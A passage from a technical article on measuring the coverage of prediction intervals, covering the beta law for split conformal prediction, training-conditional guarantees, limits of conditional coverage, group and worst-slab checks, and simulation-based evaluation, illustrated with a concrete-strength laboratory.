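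The score of 0.58 is far from the method's coverage, but it is a good estimate of the coverage of the rule that was tested. That rule's intervals contained 290 of the 500 test values, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 0.54 to 0.62 for its coverage, so about four in ten new values would fall outside its prediction intervals.

The example is also extreme because the training set is so small. With 1,000 training points, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 0.01 between rules, and the scores in the paper's network simulations stayed close to the nominal level.

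### A correct method that scores 0 or 1

The second example of Sluijterman and colleagues concerns confidence intervals for the true function. Suppose the truth is a line through the origin, f(x) = ax, and a correct method gives a 95% confidence interval for the slope a. Multiplying both ends by x gives a confidence interval for f(x). This interval contains f(x) at every x if the interval for a contains the true slope, and only at x = 0 otherwise. The fraction of test inputs at which the interval contains f(x) is therefore 1 for 95% of datasets and 0 for the other 5%, so no single dataset gives 0.95.

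A wrong slope affects prediction intervals less drastically because each outcome has its own noise, so only some of the hits become misses. The example matters most when there is hardly any noise. For instance, a network that imitates a deterministic computer simulation has prediction intervals almost the same as its confidence intervals, and one error in the fit can produce misses over a wide range of inputs.

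### Who needs which coverage

A company that will use one frozen model needs to know that model's fitted-rule coverage, which a test set from the company's own population measures. Its customers are not affected by whether the same method would have done worse with another training sample.

A regulator who approves a frozen model needs to know that model's coverage. If the approval also applies to later versions, which the manufacturer will retrain on new data, the regulator needs to know how much coverage varies from one training run to the next. The method's average coverage is not enough, because a method that averages 90% can occasionally produce a version with only 70% coverage.

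A single score is weak evidence for researchers who compare methods, because they need to know method coverage. In the straight-line example, scores of 0.76 and 0.84 could easily come from the same method fitted to two different training samples. A larger test set would barely help, since the standard deviation of a score is 0.072 with 500 test points and would still be 0.069 with infinitely many. To estimate the method's coverage to within two percentage points, a researcher would need about 50 new datasets and would have to fit a separate line to each.

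A single score also doesn't show how much coverage would vary across other rules fitted by the same method. The tester therefore can't put a margin of error on the score as an estimate of the method's coverage unless theory supplies that variance, as it does for split conformal prediction.

### The beta law for split conformal prediction

Take the laboratory's frozen network and its 19 calibration batches. The half-width q̂ is the eighteenth-smallest calibration error. When does the resulting rule cover less than 85% of future batches? Exactly when q̂ is smaller than the 85th percentile of the network's errors in the whole population, which requires at least 18 of the 19 calibration errors to fall below that percentile. Each does so with probability 0.85, independently of the others, so the chance is

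0.85¹⁹ + 19 × 0.15 × 0.85¹⁸ = 0.20

One calibration set in five therefore produces a rule with less than 85% coverage, although the method's average is exactly 90%.

The same argument works for any threshold t. With n calibration cases and rank k, the fitted-rule coverage C satisfies

P(C ≤ t) = P(at least k hits in n trials with probability t)

This is the beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Its mean is k/(n + 1), which is the usual conformal guarantee. The derivation assumes independent cases and a continuous distribution of errors, but nothing about the network.

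With 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, the rank is ⌈1,001 × 0.9⌉ = 901, and C follows a beta distribution with parameters 901 and 100. Its mean is 0.900 and its standard deviation is 0.0095. About 95% of calibration sets give rules with coverage between 0.881 and 0.918.

| Calibration cases | Rank | Chance of coverage below 90% | Chance of coverage below 85% | Coverage that 95% of rules exceed |
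|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18 | 42% | 20% | 0.774 |
| 30 | 28 | 41% | 15% | 0.805 |
| 100 | 91 | 45% | 6% | 0.848 |
| 1,000 | 901 | 48% | under 0.001% | 0.884 |

At every calibration-set size in the table, nearly half of all rules fall short of the nominal level, because the guarantee applies only to mean coverage. More calibration data reduces the size of the shortfall but not how often it occurs. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues confirmed the law by simulating 10,000 calibration sets, and note that with 100 calibration cases, about one rule in ten covers less than 86%.

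*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) studies what happens when the assumptions fail. Dependence between calibration cases, such as batches from the same plant, changes the distribution of coverage. The paper measures the departure from the beta law by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The method's coverage cannot differ from k/(n + 1) by more than this distance.

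Theory already gives the coverage of conformal classifiers. Boman argues that any deviation from the nominal level comes from chance or a faulty implementation, and that papers therefore need not report coverage as an evaluation metric. This is reasonable when comparing methods, where the size of the prediction sets is more informative. But once a company deploys a particular rule, the chance deviation is a fixed property of that rule, which a test set can estimate. A test set can also reveal faulty code or calibration data from the wrong population.

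A researcher who uses a coverage score to check an implementation has to allow for random variation in both the calibration set and the test set. The two variances add, so with 1,000 cases in each set, the score has a standard deviation of 0.013, compared with 0.0095 from either set alone. A correct implementation of 90% intervals will therefore usually score between 0.874 and 0.926.

The laboratory can also combine the calibration and test samples. Before the test, the beta distribution with parameters 901 and 100 describes what the laboratory knows about its rule's coverage. Bayes' rule adds the test's 880 hits and 120 misses to those parameters. The updated distribution has a mean of 0.890 and puts 95% of its probability between 0.876 and 0.903, whereas the test alone gives a Wilson interval of 0.858 to 0.899. The narrower range is valid only if both samples come from the same population,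 so a tester who doubts that should rely on the test alone.

### A simple bound, the exact law and tolerance limits

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved both a simple guarantee for the fitted rule and a sharper one. The simple guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets,

miss rate ≤ α + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

The bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent bounded quantities is likely to stray from its mean. For 1,000 calibration cases, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term in the bound is 0.039, so coverage is at least 86.1% with 95% confidence. The exact distribution of coverage raises that figure to 88.4%. The difference is larger for the chance that coverage falls below 88%, which is at most 45% by Hoeffding's inequality but is actually 2%.

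Vovk's sharper version keeps the binomial probability instead of bounding it with Hoeffding's inequality. For continuous errors, its condition is both necessary and sufficient, so no better guarantee is possible. Any statistics package can evaluate this condition, so there is little reason to use the simple Hoeffding bound for a real calibration set, though that bound is still useful in proofs. For example, *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) combines it with other inequalities to limit how often coverage at individual inputs can be low.

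The underlying idea is much older than conformal prediction. Bian and Barber trace it to the tolerance limits of Samuel Wilks in 1941 and Abraham Wald in 1943. A tolerance limit is a range, calculated from n measurements of one quantity, that contains at least a stated share of future measurements with a stated confidence. Wilks's problem had no inputs x and no predictive model, but a frozen network's absolute errors are also measurements of one quantity, so q̂ is an upper tolerance limit for them. Vovk shows that both of his guarantees follow from the classical results.

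### Corrections for the one rule in use

A laboratory that wants at least 90% coverage from its own rule, and not just on average, can choose a higher rank. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues describe an algorithm that searches the beta distributions for the lowest rank that satisfies the user's minimum coverage and confidence level. For 90% coverage with 95% confidence and 1,000 calibration cases, that rank is 916 instead of 901.

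A test of 1,000 cases also needs 916 hits to show 90% coverage, because testing and calibration use the same binomial calculation. In testing, the width is fixed and the number of hits is random, whereas calibration fixes the number of hits and uses whatever width produces it. Vovk points out this similarity between calibration and hold-out testing.

The intervals are wider as a result. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 5 MPa, the half-width rises from about 8.2 to 8.6 MPa with 1,000 calibration cases. With 100 cases, the rank goes from 91 to 96 and the half-width is about 9.8 MPa. The recipe in Vovk's paper, subtracting Hoeffding's margin from α, would give a half-width of about 9.4 MPa even with 1,000 cases.

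The laboratory cannot get this guarantee with 19 batches. Its largest calibration error is 11.5 MPa, and the confidence that intervals of that half-width have at least 90% coverage is only 1 − 0.9¹⁹ = 86%. It would need 29 batches to reach 95%. With fewer, it must accept a lower minimum coverage or a lower confidence, as Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues suggest when intervals become too wide to be useful. They developed the correction for engineering models that need a separate calibration for each region of the input space, such as each part of an aircraft's surface. Even a large dataset may have only a few cases per region.

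Zwart makes the same calculation for two-class classifiers, calls it Small-Sample Beta Correction, and picks the least conservative threshold that meets the user's request. Zwart then uses a separate audit set to measure other properties of the fixed rule, such as how often it does not return a single class.

The 95% confidence in all these corrections refers to the draw of the calibration set. One in twenty laboratories that follow the procedure correctly will still have a rule with less than 90% coverage, and they can detect this only with new labelled cases, not from their calibration errors.

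### Methods that reuse the training data

Split conformal prediction can't use the calibration cases to train the network. Two related methods avoid this limitation. Full conformal prediction pairs a new input with a candidate value y and trains on all the data plus this pair. It keeps y in the prediction set if the error on the added pair is not unusually large compared with the other errors. Repeating this for every candidate y is impractical for most networks. The jackknife+ trains n models, each without one of the n cases, and records each model's error on the case it did not see. The interval for a new input combines the n predictions, each widened by the corresponding error.

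Full conformal prediction guarantees a method coverage of 1 − α, and the jackknife+ guarantees 1 − 2α, provided that the order of the training cases does not affect the result. Bian and Barber proved that neither can guarantee anything similar for the fitted rule without further assumptions. For any sample size n ≥ 2 and any distribution in which no single input has positive probability, they construct a training algorithm for which

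P(miss rate ≥ 1 − 1/n²) ≥ α − 6√(ln n/n)

With α = 0.1 and a million cases, the right-hand side is 0.078, so at least 7.8% of training sets lead to rules that miss almost every time. The rest lead to rules that miss rarely enough to keep average coverage at the guaranteed level. Below about 38,000 cases the right-hand side is negative and the inequality is trivially true. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* contains a similar construction in which the miss rate is exactly 1 with probability close to α.

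The algorithm in the proof works like a checksum. It sorts inputs into numbered bins, adds up the bin numbers of all the training cases, and takes the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Depending on the result, it predicts either zero or a huge number. For the jackknife+, the proof is constructed so that about a tenth of training sets are bad. In a bad set, every model predicts zero for the case left out of its training, so all the recorded errors are small. But most of the models predict the huge number for a new input, so the interval is narrow and far from the outcome.

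Bian and Barber call their algorithms extremely unrealistic, so they also simulated an ordinary method, ridge regression with a very small penalty, on 500 training cases with 125, 250, 500 or 1,000 input variables. With 500 variables, one per training case, small changes in the data greatly altered the fitted model, and full conformal prediction and the jackknife+ had miss rates well above the nominal 10% in a large fraction of the 200 trials. Their miss rates stayed near 10% with the other numbers of variables. Split conformal prediction, which trained on only 250 cases, was most unstable with 250 variables, but its miss rates stayed near 10% even then.

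In split conformal prediction, the calibration errors are independent of one another once the network is frozen. But in the jackknife+, each case helps to train the models that produce the other cases' errors, so all the errors can be misleadingly small together. A compromise called CV+ divides the data into K groups of m cases and leaves out one group at a time. Bian and Barber proved that its miss rate is at most 2α + √(2 ln(K/δ)/m) with probability at least 1 − δ. For nominal 90% intervals from 10,000 cases in ten groups, this bound guarantees only 70% coverage with 95% confidence, although CV+ did much better in the simulation.

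Bian and Barber conjectured that algorithmic stability would rule out the bad cases. A training algorithm is stable if adding or removing a few cases barely changes its predictions. Liang and Barber (2025), in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*, proved the conjecture for both methods. Let β be the average change in a prediction when m cases join the n training cases. If the user widens the jackknife+ interval by γ at each end, the miss rate is below

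α + 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2 min(n, m))) + 2∛(2β/γ)

with probability at least 1 − 3δ − ∛(2β/γ). As the dataset grows, it is enough that the effect of adding one case shrinks to zero.

The cube root makes this condition very demanding for a dataset of ordinary size. Suppose the laboratory widens its intervals by 1 MPa at each end and wants the last term to add at most ten percentage points to the miss rate. Then adding m cases can change the average prediction by at most 0.00006 MPa, and m has to be in the hundreds or thousands to keep the middle term small. Retrained networks probably differ by far more than that. Ridge regression and bagging, which averages models trained on random subsets of the data, are known to be stable, but most modern algorithms are too complex to analyse. Liang and Barber also cite a 2023 proof by Kim and Barber that any test able to certify stability without assumptions has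 little more power than guessing.

A laboratory can still use the jackknife+. The finished rule is fixed, so the laboratory can measure its coverage on a separate test set with the usual binomial margin. But it has no useful guarantee of that coverage before the test.

### Do test cases share the model's error?

Starting from Bayesian models, Gopal (2021) argues in *Why Calibration Error Is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty* that coverage scores are unsuitable for models that include model uncertainty, because the test cases are not independent. If the network is wrong about the true function, it is wrong for all the test cases at once.

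His example has one unknown parameter θ, to which the model assigns a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each outcome is θ plus independent normal noise with variance 1. The prediction for any single outcome is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, so its 90% interval is ±2.33. If the true θ is 0.5, which is quite likely under the model's distribution, the interval contains 96% of outcomes. If θ is 2, it contains only 63%. Enlarging the test set would not bring the score to 90% in either case, although the model's distribution for θ was reasonable and coverage averaged over that distribution is exactly 90%.

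The test cases are dependent if one does not know θ and averages over it. A miss on the first case then makes it more likely that θ is far from zero, and lowers the probability of a hit on the second from 90% to about 75%. In practice, though, the laboratory faces only one value of θ. With θ and the interval both fixed, each new outcome has the same probability of being a hit, independently of the others, so the number of hits follows the binomial law. A score of 0.96 is then an accurate estimate of the coverage that users will get.

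Gopal's objection therefore leaves the margin of error for a fitted rule intact. It does refute the common inference that a model whose coverage differs from the nominal level must have estimated its uncertainty wrongly. Nor does matching the nominal level show that the model is right. If the outcomes came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, the intervals would score 90%, but the model would be wrong, because under the model, outcomes have variance 1 around a common centre.

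As a remedy, Gopal proposes posterior predictive checks. The tester draws a θ from the model's posterior, simulates a test set with that θ, calculates the coverage score, and repeats this many times. The real score should look like a typical simulated one. In the example, both 0.96 and 0.63 would pass, because both are compatible with the posterior for θ. The check is a sensible test of the posterior, but it doesn't test whether the intervals are fit for use, since a model can pass even when a customer gets 63% coverage from its 90% intervals.

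The design effect from the previous section quantifies the dependence. When the method is being evaluated, all the cases in one test set form a single cluster because they share one fitted rule. The intraclass correlation ρ is the variance of coverage between rules divided by c(1 − c), where c is the method's coverage, and the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ. In the straight-line example, ρ is about 0.03, so even an infinite test set provides only as much evidence about the method as about 33 independent cases. The limit is one case for the confidence interval that is right everywhere or nowhere. For split conformal prediction, the beta law gives ρ = 1/(n + 2), so the limit is n + 2 cases, or 21 for the laboratory with 19 calibration batches.

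## Average coverage and coverage for an individual case

An engineer about to pour a batch needs to know the coverage for that recipe, but average coverage across recipes can be exactly right even if the coverage is wrong for every recipe.

### How errors cancel in the average

Let p(x) be a fixed rule's pointwise coverage at input x. Fitted-rule coverage is the average of p(x), weighted by how common each input is:

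c = Σ P(X = x) × p(x)

For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum. Two rules with the same c can have completely different p(x), and we can't distinguish them by their coverage scores, because the binomial distribution of the number of hits depends only on c.

The weather forecaster in Sluijterman and colleagues' example could also reach 90% by being right on 85% of winter days and 95% of summer days, if the two seasons are equally long. The forecasts would then miss three times as often in winter as in summer. Simple split conformal prediction easily produces uneven coverage like this because it gives every case an interval of the same width. An interval of ±8.2 MPa covers 94% of outcomes where the network's errors have a standard deviation of 4.4 MPa, but only 74% where it is 7.3 MPa.

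Average coverage limits how low coverage can be in a large group. If average coverage is c and a group makes up a share w of all cases, the group's miss rate is at most (1 − c)/w. With 90% average coverage, a group that makes up half of the cases has at least 80% coverage, and one that makes up a fifth has at least 50%. A group that makes up a tenth or less can have zero coverage. In a medical example from *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, the intervals for patients under 25 never contain the true value, and higher coverage for older patients makes up for this in the average.

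Intervals with correct average coverage can still be useless. A rule that reports the whole number line for 90% of cases and an empty interval for the rest has exactly 90% coverage. Its infinite mean width would reveal the problem, but a small mean width doesn't rule out poor coverage for some inputs. *Conditional Coverage Estimation for High-Quality Prediction Intervals*, by Huang, Lam and Zhang, gives an example in which the outcome is always 0 for 95% of inputs and can be anything between 0 and 1 for the other 5%. The narrowest intervals with 95% average coverage consist of the single point 0 at every input, so they miss every outcome in the harder 5%. Minimising width at a fixed average coverage, as Pearce and colleagues do, can therefore concentrate the misses on the inputs where outcomes are hardest to predict.

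### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every input

Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that when inputs are continuous, a method that guarantees coverage at individual inputs for every data distribution must give uselessly wide intervals. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, by Rina Foygel Barber and three co-authors, restates the result. Suppose a method guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α at almost every input, averaged over training sets, for every possible distribution of the data. Then, whatever the actual distribution, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input whose individual probability is zero. Every individual input has zero probability when inputs are continuous, so the expected length is infinite almost everywhere.

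*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) gives a short proof, illustrated here with concrete whose strength lies between 0 and 100 MPa. Consider two worlds that differ only in the strengths of batches made to one exact recipe, x₀. In the first, these batches have strengths near 40 MPa, like those made to similar recipes. In the second, their strengths are uniformly distributed between 0 and 100 MPa.

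No training set will contain exactly x₀, so training data look the same in both worlds, and the method must produce the same distribution of intervals at x₀ in both. In the second world, the interval must contain an evenly spread outcome with 90% probability, so its average length must be at least 90 MPa. The average length must therefore be at least 90 MPa in the first world too, although about 16 MPa would have been enough there. If strengths had no upper limit, the same argument would work for any range, so the average length would be infinite.

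The method therefore does no better at x₀ than a random rule that returns the full range with 90% probability and an empty interval otherwise. This rule also has 90% pointwise coverage at every recipe, provided the probability is taken over the rule's randomness too, so even correct pointwise coverage does not make an interval informative.

*Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (2024) has a version of the proof that may seem less artificial, because it changes the outcomes over a small region of inputs instead of for a single freak recipe. The region has a probability of at most ε/n, where n is the number of cases in the sample. If that probability is 1 in 100,000, for example, 99% of samples of 1,000 cases include none from the region. Such samples give the method no evidence that outcomes there are different.

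The theorem rules out a guarantee without assumptions, but a particular network may still have nearly correct coverage everywhere. With the right assumptions, a guarantee is possible. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the textbook interval for a linear model has exact coverage at every x if the relationship is linear and the noise is normal with constant variance. Under those assumptions, data from other inputs determine what happens at x₀, so the second world can't exist.

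One compromise is to require coverage only in subgroups above a certain size. Barber and colleagues consider a guarantee of 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. Raising average coverage to 99.5% achieves this, because even if all the misses fell in one such subgroup, its miss rate would be at most 0.005/0.1 = 5%. They prove that no method can do essentially better without assumptions. If errors are normal with the same spread everywhere, 99.5% intervals are about 43% wider than 95% intervals. Split conformal prediction also needs at least 199 calibration cases for a finite 99.5% interval, compared with 19 for a 95% interval.

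A coverage guarantee for every subgroup forces all intervals to reach far into the tails of the outcome distribution. Continuous inputs almost never repeat, so one could identify the cases with the most extreme outcomes by their inputs alone. Those cases form a subgroup, and the guarantee has to hold for it too.

### Why no test can confirm it

Testing has the same difficulty. If every test batch has a different recipe, the tester sees only one hit or miss at each x, which is very little evidence about p(x). Suppose one rule has 90% coverage at every recipe. Another has 100% coverage at nine-tenths of recipes and 0% at the rest, which are scattered so irregularly that results at similar recipes don't help identify them. With 1,000 different recipes, either rule produces about 900 hits in no recognisable pattern, so no statistic can be used to distinguish the two rules.

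p(x) is the average of the hits (1) and misses (0) at x, so estimating it is a regression problem, which Huang and colleagues consider arguably as hard as the original one. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists several proofs that inference about such conditional averages is also impossible without assumptions.

A test can still show that pointwise coverage falls short for some inputs. If a rule covers only 60 of 100 high-strength batches, p(x) must be below 90% for some of their recipes. But a test that finds no such group cannot rule out one that nobody looked for. A tester can check pointwise coverage directly only for an input that can be repeated. The laboratory could pour 100 batches to one recipe and apply the binomial margins to that recipe alone. Such repetition is easy in a computer simulation.

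### Guarantees for groups named in advance

Guarantees are possible again when the user chooses the groups beforehand. If the groups don't overlap, the laboratory can split the calibration set by group and calculate a separate q̂ for each. This method, called Mondrian conformal prediction, guarantees average coverage within every group.

The drawback of separate calibration is that each group has a smaller calibration set. Suppose the laboratory has 1,000 calibration batches, 50 from each of 20 plants. The rank for 90% intervals is 46 out of 50, so by the beta law, each plant's coverage has a mean of 90.2% and a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points. A single q̂ from all 1,000 batches would have a standard deviation of less than one point, but only for coverage averaged over the plants. With separate calibration, each plant has an 11% chance of coverage below 85%, so about two of the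 20 will probably fall below that level.

Groups often overlap, as when the laboratory wants correct coverage both for each plant and for each type of cement. Barber and colleagues propose calculating q̂ for every group that contains the new case and using the largest. This is safe but can make the intervals much too wide, and it is hard to compute for many groups. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) instead makes q̂ a sum of adjustments, one for each group that contains the case. The adjustments are fitted to the calibration errors by quantile regression, with the new case included at a trial value for its outcome. An earlier method leaves out the new case, and in the paper's simulations its coverage could be far too low even with fairly large samples.

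For a collection of |G| groups and n calibration cases, their method guarantees that coverage in a group g lies between

1 − α and 1 − α + |G|/((n + 1) × P(g))

where P(g) is the group's share of the population. With 20 groups of 5% each and 10,000 calibration cases, coverage lies between 90% and 94%. With 1,000 cases the upper limit exceeds 100%, so nothing prevents the intervals from being far too wide. A randomised version has exactly 90% coverage in every group, at the cost of a chance element in each interval.

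These guarantees still average over calibration sets. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a bound for the user's own calibration set. The possible error in a group's coverage is roughly proportional to √(|G|/n) divided by the group's share. Such a general bound can require a lot of data. For a group with a 5% share, at 95% confidence, one term falls below five percentage points only with about 1.1 million calibration cases. Calibrating 20 plants separately needs far fewer cases, because the beta law is exact and the plants don't overlap.

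### Reweighted populations and smoothness

Groups are a special case of a more general idea. Gibbs and colleagues start from the fact that pointwise coverage is correct exactly when

E[f(X) × (1{Y ∈ Ĉ(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0

for every function f. A non-negative f acts as a set of weights that makes some inputs more common and others rarer. If f is constant, the equation states only that average coverage is correct. If f is 1 inside a group and 0 outside, it states that the group's coverage is correct. A bell-shaped f gives most weight to recipes near a chosen one.

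Their method guarantees coverage for all weightings built from a fixed, finite list of functions, and a longer list requires more calibration data. For unlimited families of weightings, it can't guarantee 90% coverage, but it can estimate the actual coverage for each weighting. Knowing which functions to list is difficult. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports this problem with corrupted images and wildlife photographs, where nobody could specify how the inputs would change, so its experiments used a generic set of bell-shaped functions.

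A guarantee can also require coverage in every neighbourhood, such as every ball of similar recipes that contains at least a share δ of all cases. Barber and colleagues measure the richness of such a collection of sets by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the sets can divide up in every possible way. For balls in d dimensions, it is d + 1. With n calibration cases, their method gives nearly the best intervals possible for a method of its kind if the VC dimension is well below δn/(ln n)². The concrete benchmark has eight inputs, so the dimension is 9. For δ = 0.1, the limit is about 2 with 1,000 calibration cases and 75 with 100,000, up to an unspecified constant. If there are more than twice as many inputs as calibration cases, which is common with images, a guarantee for all balls and all exchangeable data requires intervals as wide as a guarantee for every subgroup does.

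Under a smoothness assumption, the distribution of outcomes changes only gradually with x, so a method can estimate it from nearby cases and use smaller neighbourhoods as the data grow. Coverage then approaches the nominal level at every x, but the number of cases needed rises steeply with the number of input variables. Dividing each variable into five ranges gives 25 cells for two variables and 390,625 for eight. Fifty cases per cell would require 1,250 cases for two variables and almost 20 million for eight.

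Much stronger assumptions avoid this problem. If the noise has the same symmetric, single-peaked distribution at every input and the network's predictions converge to the true function, ordinary split conformal intervals converge to the best interval at each input. In real data, the noise often varies between inputs, which is the reason to check coverage in different groups.

### Coverage within bins and groups

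The simplest check is to sort the test cases into groups and calculate a coverage score for each. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (Pernot, 2023) distinguishes two ways to group them. Grouping by predicted uncertainty, such as interval width, tests consistency, which is whether wide and narrow intervals both contain the true value at the stated rate. Grouping by an input, such as cement content, tests adaptivity, which is whether coverage matches the stated rate across the range of that input.

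Pernot constructed six artificial datasets of 5,000 cases to show that predictions can have some of these properties without the others. In one, the true noise varied with the input, but the predicted uncertainty was the same for every case. The predictions were calibrated on average, and checking consistency added no information because there was only one level of uncertainty. However, the predictions failed on adaptivity. The ±8.2 MPa intervals from simple split conformal prediction have the same weakness, and sorting them by width cannot reveal it because they all have the same width.

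Grouping cases by the outcome itself is a mistake. Even perfect intervals miss the most extreme outcomes, so a group made up of those outcomes can have a coverage score of zero (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025, *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*).

Pernot notes a conflict between bin size and statistical power. Small bins come closer to individual cases but contain too few cases to test. Suppose a tester divides 1,000 test batches into 20 groups of 50 and requires 90% coverage in each. Even if every group's true coverage is exactly 90%, the group scores have a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points, and there is a 70% chance that the lowest score is 82% or less.

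If the risk of a false alarm is limited to 5% per group, 40 or fewer hits out of 50 count as evidence of low coverage. A group with correct coverage scores that low 2.5% of the time, so the chance of at least one false alarm among 20 such groups is 39%. Dividing the 5% limit by 20 lowers the threshold to 37 hits and the overall chance of a false alarm to 2%, but the stricter test misses most groups with serious problems.

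| True coverage of the group | Chance of an alarm at 40 or fewer hits | Chance of an alarm at 37 or fewer hits |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| 85% | 21% | 3% |
| 80% | 56% | 19% |
| 70% | 96% | 78% |

A group with 80% coverage has twice the promised miss rate, yet the corrected test detects it less than one time in five. To detect it four times in five, the tester would need about 165 cases per group, or 3,300 in total. If only a few groups matter, such as high-strength mixes, the tester can improve the chance of detection by naming them before the test and testing only those.

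Many papers average the absolute differences between each group's measured coverage and the nominal level, and call the result the coverage gap. In the example, this gap would be about 3.3 percentage points even if all 20 groups had a true coverage of exactly 90%, because chance deviations above and below 90% don't cancel when their absolute values are averaged. A reported gap therefore means little without the value that chance alone would produce for groups of that size.

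*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) groups cases by an estimate of how likely the model is to be correct. This focuses on cases where the model is probably weak, even with many inputs. Finer groups still give a stronger guarantee but leave fewer cases in each, which makes the prediction sets larger.

### Searching for the worst region

A tester who doesn't know which groups matter can search for the region with the lowest coverage. The best-known version of this search, worst-slab coverage, defines a region as all cases whose weighted sum of inputs, v·x, lies between two limits. Each region must contain at least a chosen share of the test set. A computer tries many random weightings and limits and reports the lowest coverage score it finds.

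The result is too low, because the search favors slabs that scored badly by chance. Braun and colleagues showed this in a simulation with eight inputs, of which only the first affected the noise. They compared constant-width conformal intervals, whose pointwise coverage ranges from almost 100% to about 66%, with ideal intervals that have exactly 90% coverage everywhere. With 1,500 test cases, the lowest slab score was 0.74 for the constant-width intervals and 0.79 for the ideal ones. A tester who saw only the 0.79 would have rejected the ideal intervals. Their lowest slab score was still below 90% with 50,000 cases.

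Splitting the test set removes the bias. The tester searches for the worst slab in one half and calculates its coverage from the other half, where the binomial margins apply. If the test set has 1,500 cases and the slab contains a tenth of them, the second half has about 75 cases in the slab, and the coverage estimate has a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points.

### Training a classifier to predict the misses

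In their main proposal, Braun and colleagues (2026) replace groups and slabs with a classifier. They label each test case 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, then train a second model to predict this label from the inputs. If coverage is 90% at every input, no model can do better than always predicting 0.9. If a model does better, coverage differs from 90% at some inputs.

They call the improvement the excess risk of the target coverage, or ERT. The version they recommend is simple to calculate:

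1. Divide the test set into five parts. For each part, train the classifier h on the other four, so that it never scores a case it has already seen.
2. If h predicts coverage above 0.9 for a case, record 0.1 for a hit and −0.9 for a miss.
3. If h predicts coverage below 0.9, record −0.1 for a hit and 0.9 for a miss.
4. Average the recorded values over all cases.

The expected result equals the average distance between p(x) and 0.9 if the classifier is always on the correct side of 0.9, and is smaller otherwise. Apart from chance variation, the estimate is therefore a lower bound on that distance. For the rule that covers 94% of ordinary mixes and 74% of high-strength mixes, which are a fifth of all batches, the average distance is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.064. With 1,000 test cases, the standard error is about 0.009, so a classifier that recognises high-strength mixes would easily reveal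 the uneven coverage.

In the simulation with 1,500 cases, the estimate was 0.091 for the constant-width intervals, whose true value was 0.098, and −0.005 for the ideal intervals. The coverage gap for groups formed by a clustering algorithm was almost the same for both, at 0.016 and 0.014. The algorithm used all eight inputs, seven of which were unrelated to coverage. On eight real datasets, clustering recovered on average 34% of the largest deviation that any classifier found. LightGBM, a fast method based on decision trees, recovered 69%, and the best classifier, a pretrained model for tabular data, recovered 73%.

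The classifier uses the test cases more efficiently, but it can't make up for having too few of them. If one group of 50 batches has 80% coverage and the other 950 batches have exactly 90%, the average distance from 90% is only 0.005, about half the standard error. A value near zero may also mean that the classifier was too weak to find the pattern. Errors in average coverage also raise ERT, so a rule with 93% coverage everywhere has an ERT of 0.03. Braun and colleagues therefore split ERT into one part for coverage that is too high and one for coverage that is too low.

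### An estimate for one case

The same classifier can give the engineer an estimate of the interval's coverage for the batch waiting to be poured. Braun and colleagues suggest keeping the interval as it is and replacing the stated 90% with h(x), which might be 75% for an unusual recipe. In Huang and colleagues' method, the network itself outputs both an interval and an estimate of that interval's coverage at x.

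To check such estimates, they group test cases with similar estimates into bins. Among cases with estimates near 75%, about three quarters should be hits. This requires far fewer cases than dividing up the inputs, because the bins cover only the range from 0 to 1, however many inputs there are. But an estimator that returns 90% for every recipe also passes this check if the rule's average coverage is 90%. Huang and colleagues prove that only the true pointwise coverage would pass in every subset of inputs with positive probability, but no finite test set can check all those subsets.

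The engineer's 75% therefore describes all the batches that receive the same estimate. The engineer's batch also belongs to other groups, and coverage might be 92% for its plant and 74% for high-strength mixes. To find out which figure is closer to the coverage for high-strength mixes from that plant, the laboratory needs enough test batches of that kind.

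## Experiments that redraw the data

A laboratory must pour one recipe many times to measure coverage for that recipe, and must repeatedly collect new data and retrain the network to measure method coverage. Both are practical with simulated data, because a computer can draw any number of datasets from a known function with known noise. Some simulation experiments repeat everything from data collection onwards, while others keep one trained network and repeat only the calibration.

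### Averaging over training sets at each input

Sluijterman and colleagues propose the following test.

1. Choose a distribution for the inputs, a true function f(x) and a noise standard deviation σ(x).
2. Draw one set of test inputs and keep it for the whole experiment.
3. Draw a training set, train the network, and record its prediction interval and confidence interval at every test input. Do this 100 times.
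4. At each test input, average the coverage over the 100 runs.

Step 4 averages over runs at a single input, so errors at different inputs cannot cancel as they do in a coverage score. For prediction intervals, the result is the prediction interval coverage fraction:

PICF(x) = (1/S) Σ [Φ((Rₛ(x) − f(x))/σ(x)) − Φ((Lₛ(x) − f(x))/σ(x))]

Here S is the number of runs, Lₛ and Rₛ are the ends of the interval in run s, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The formula doesn't use test outcomes, because the experimenter knows their distribution. If f(x) is 40 MPa, σ(x) is 4 MPa and one run gives an interval from 35 to 47 MPa, that run contributes Φ(1.75) − Φ(−1.25) = 0.85.

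The confidence interval coverage fraction, CICF(x), is the share of runs in which the confidence interval contains f(x).

To reduce the PICF values to one number, Sluijterman and colleagues use a Brier score, the average squared distance from the nominal level:

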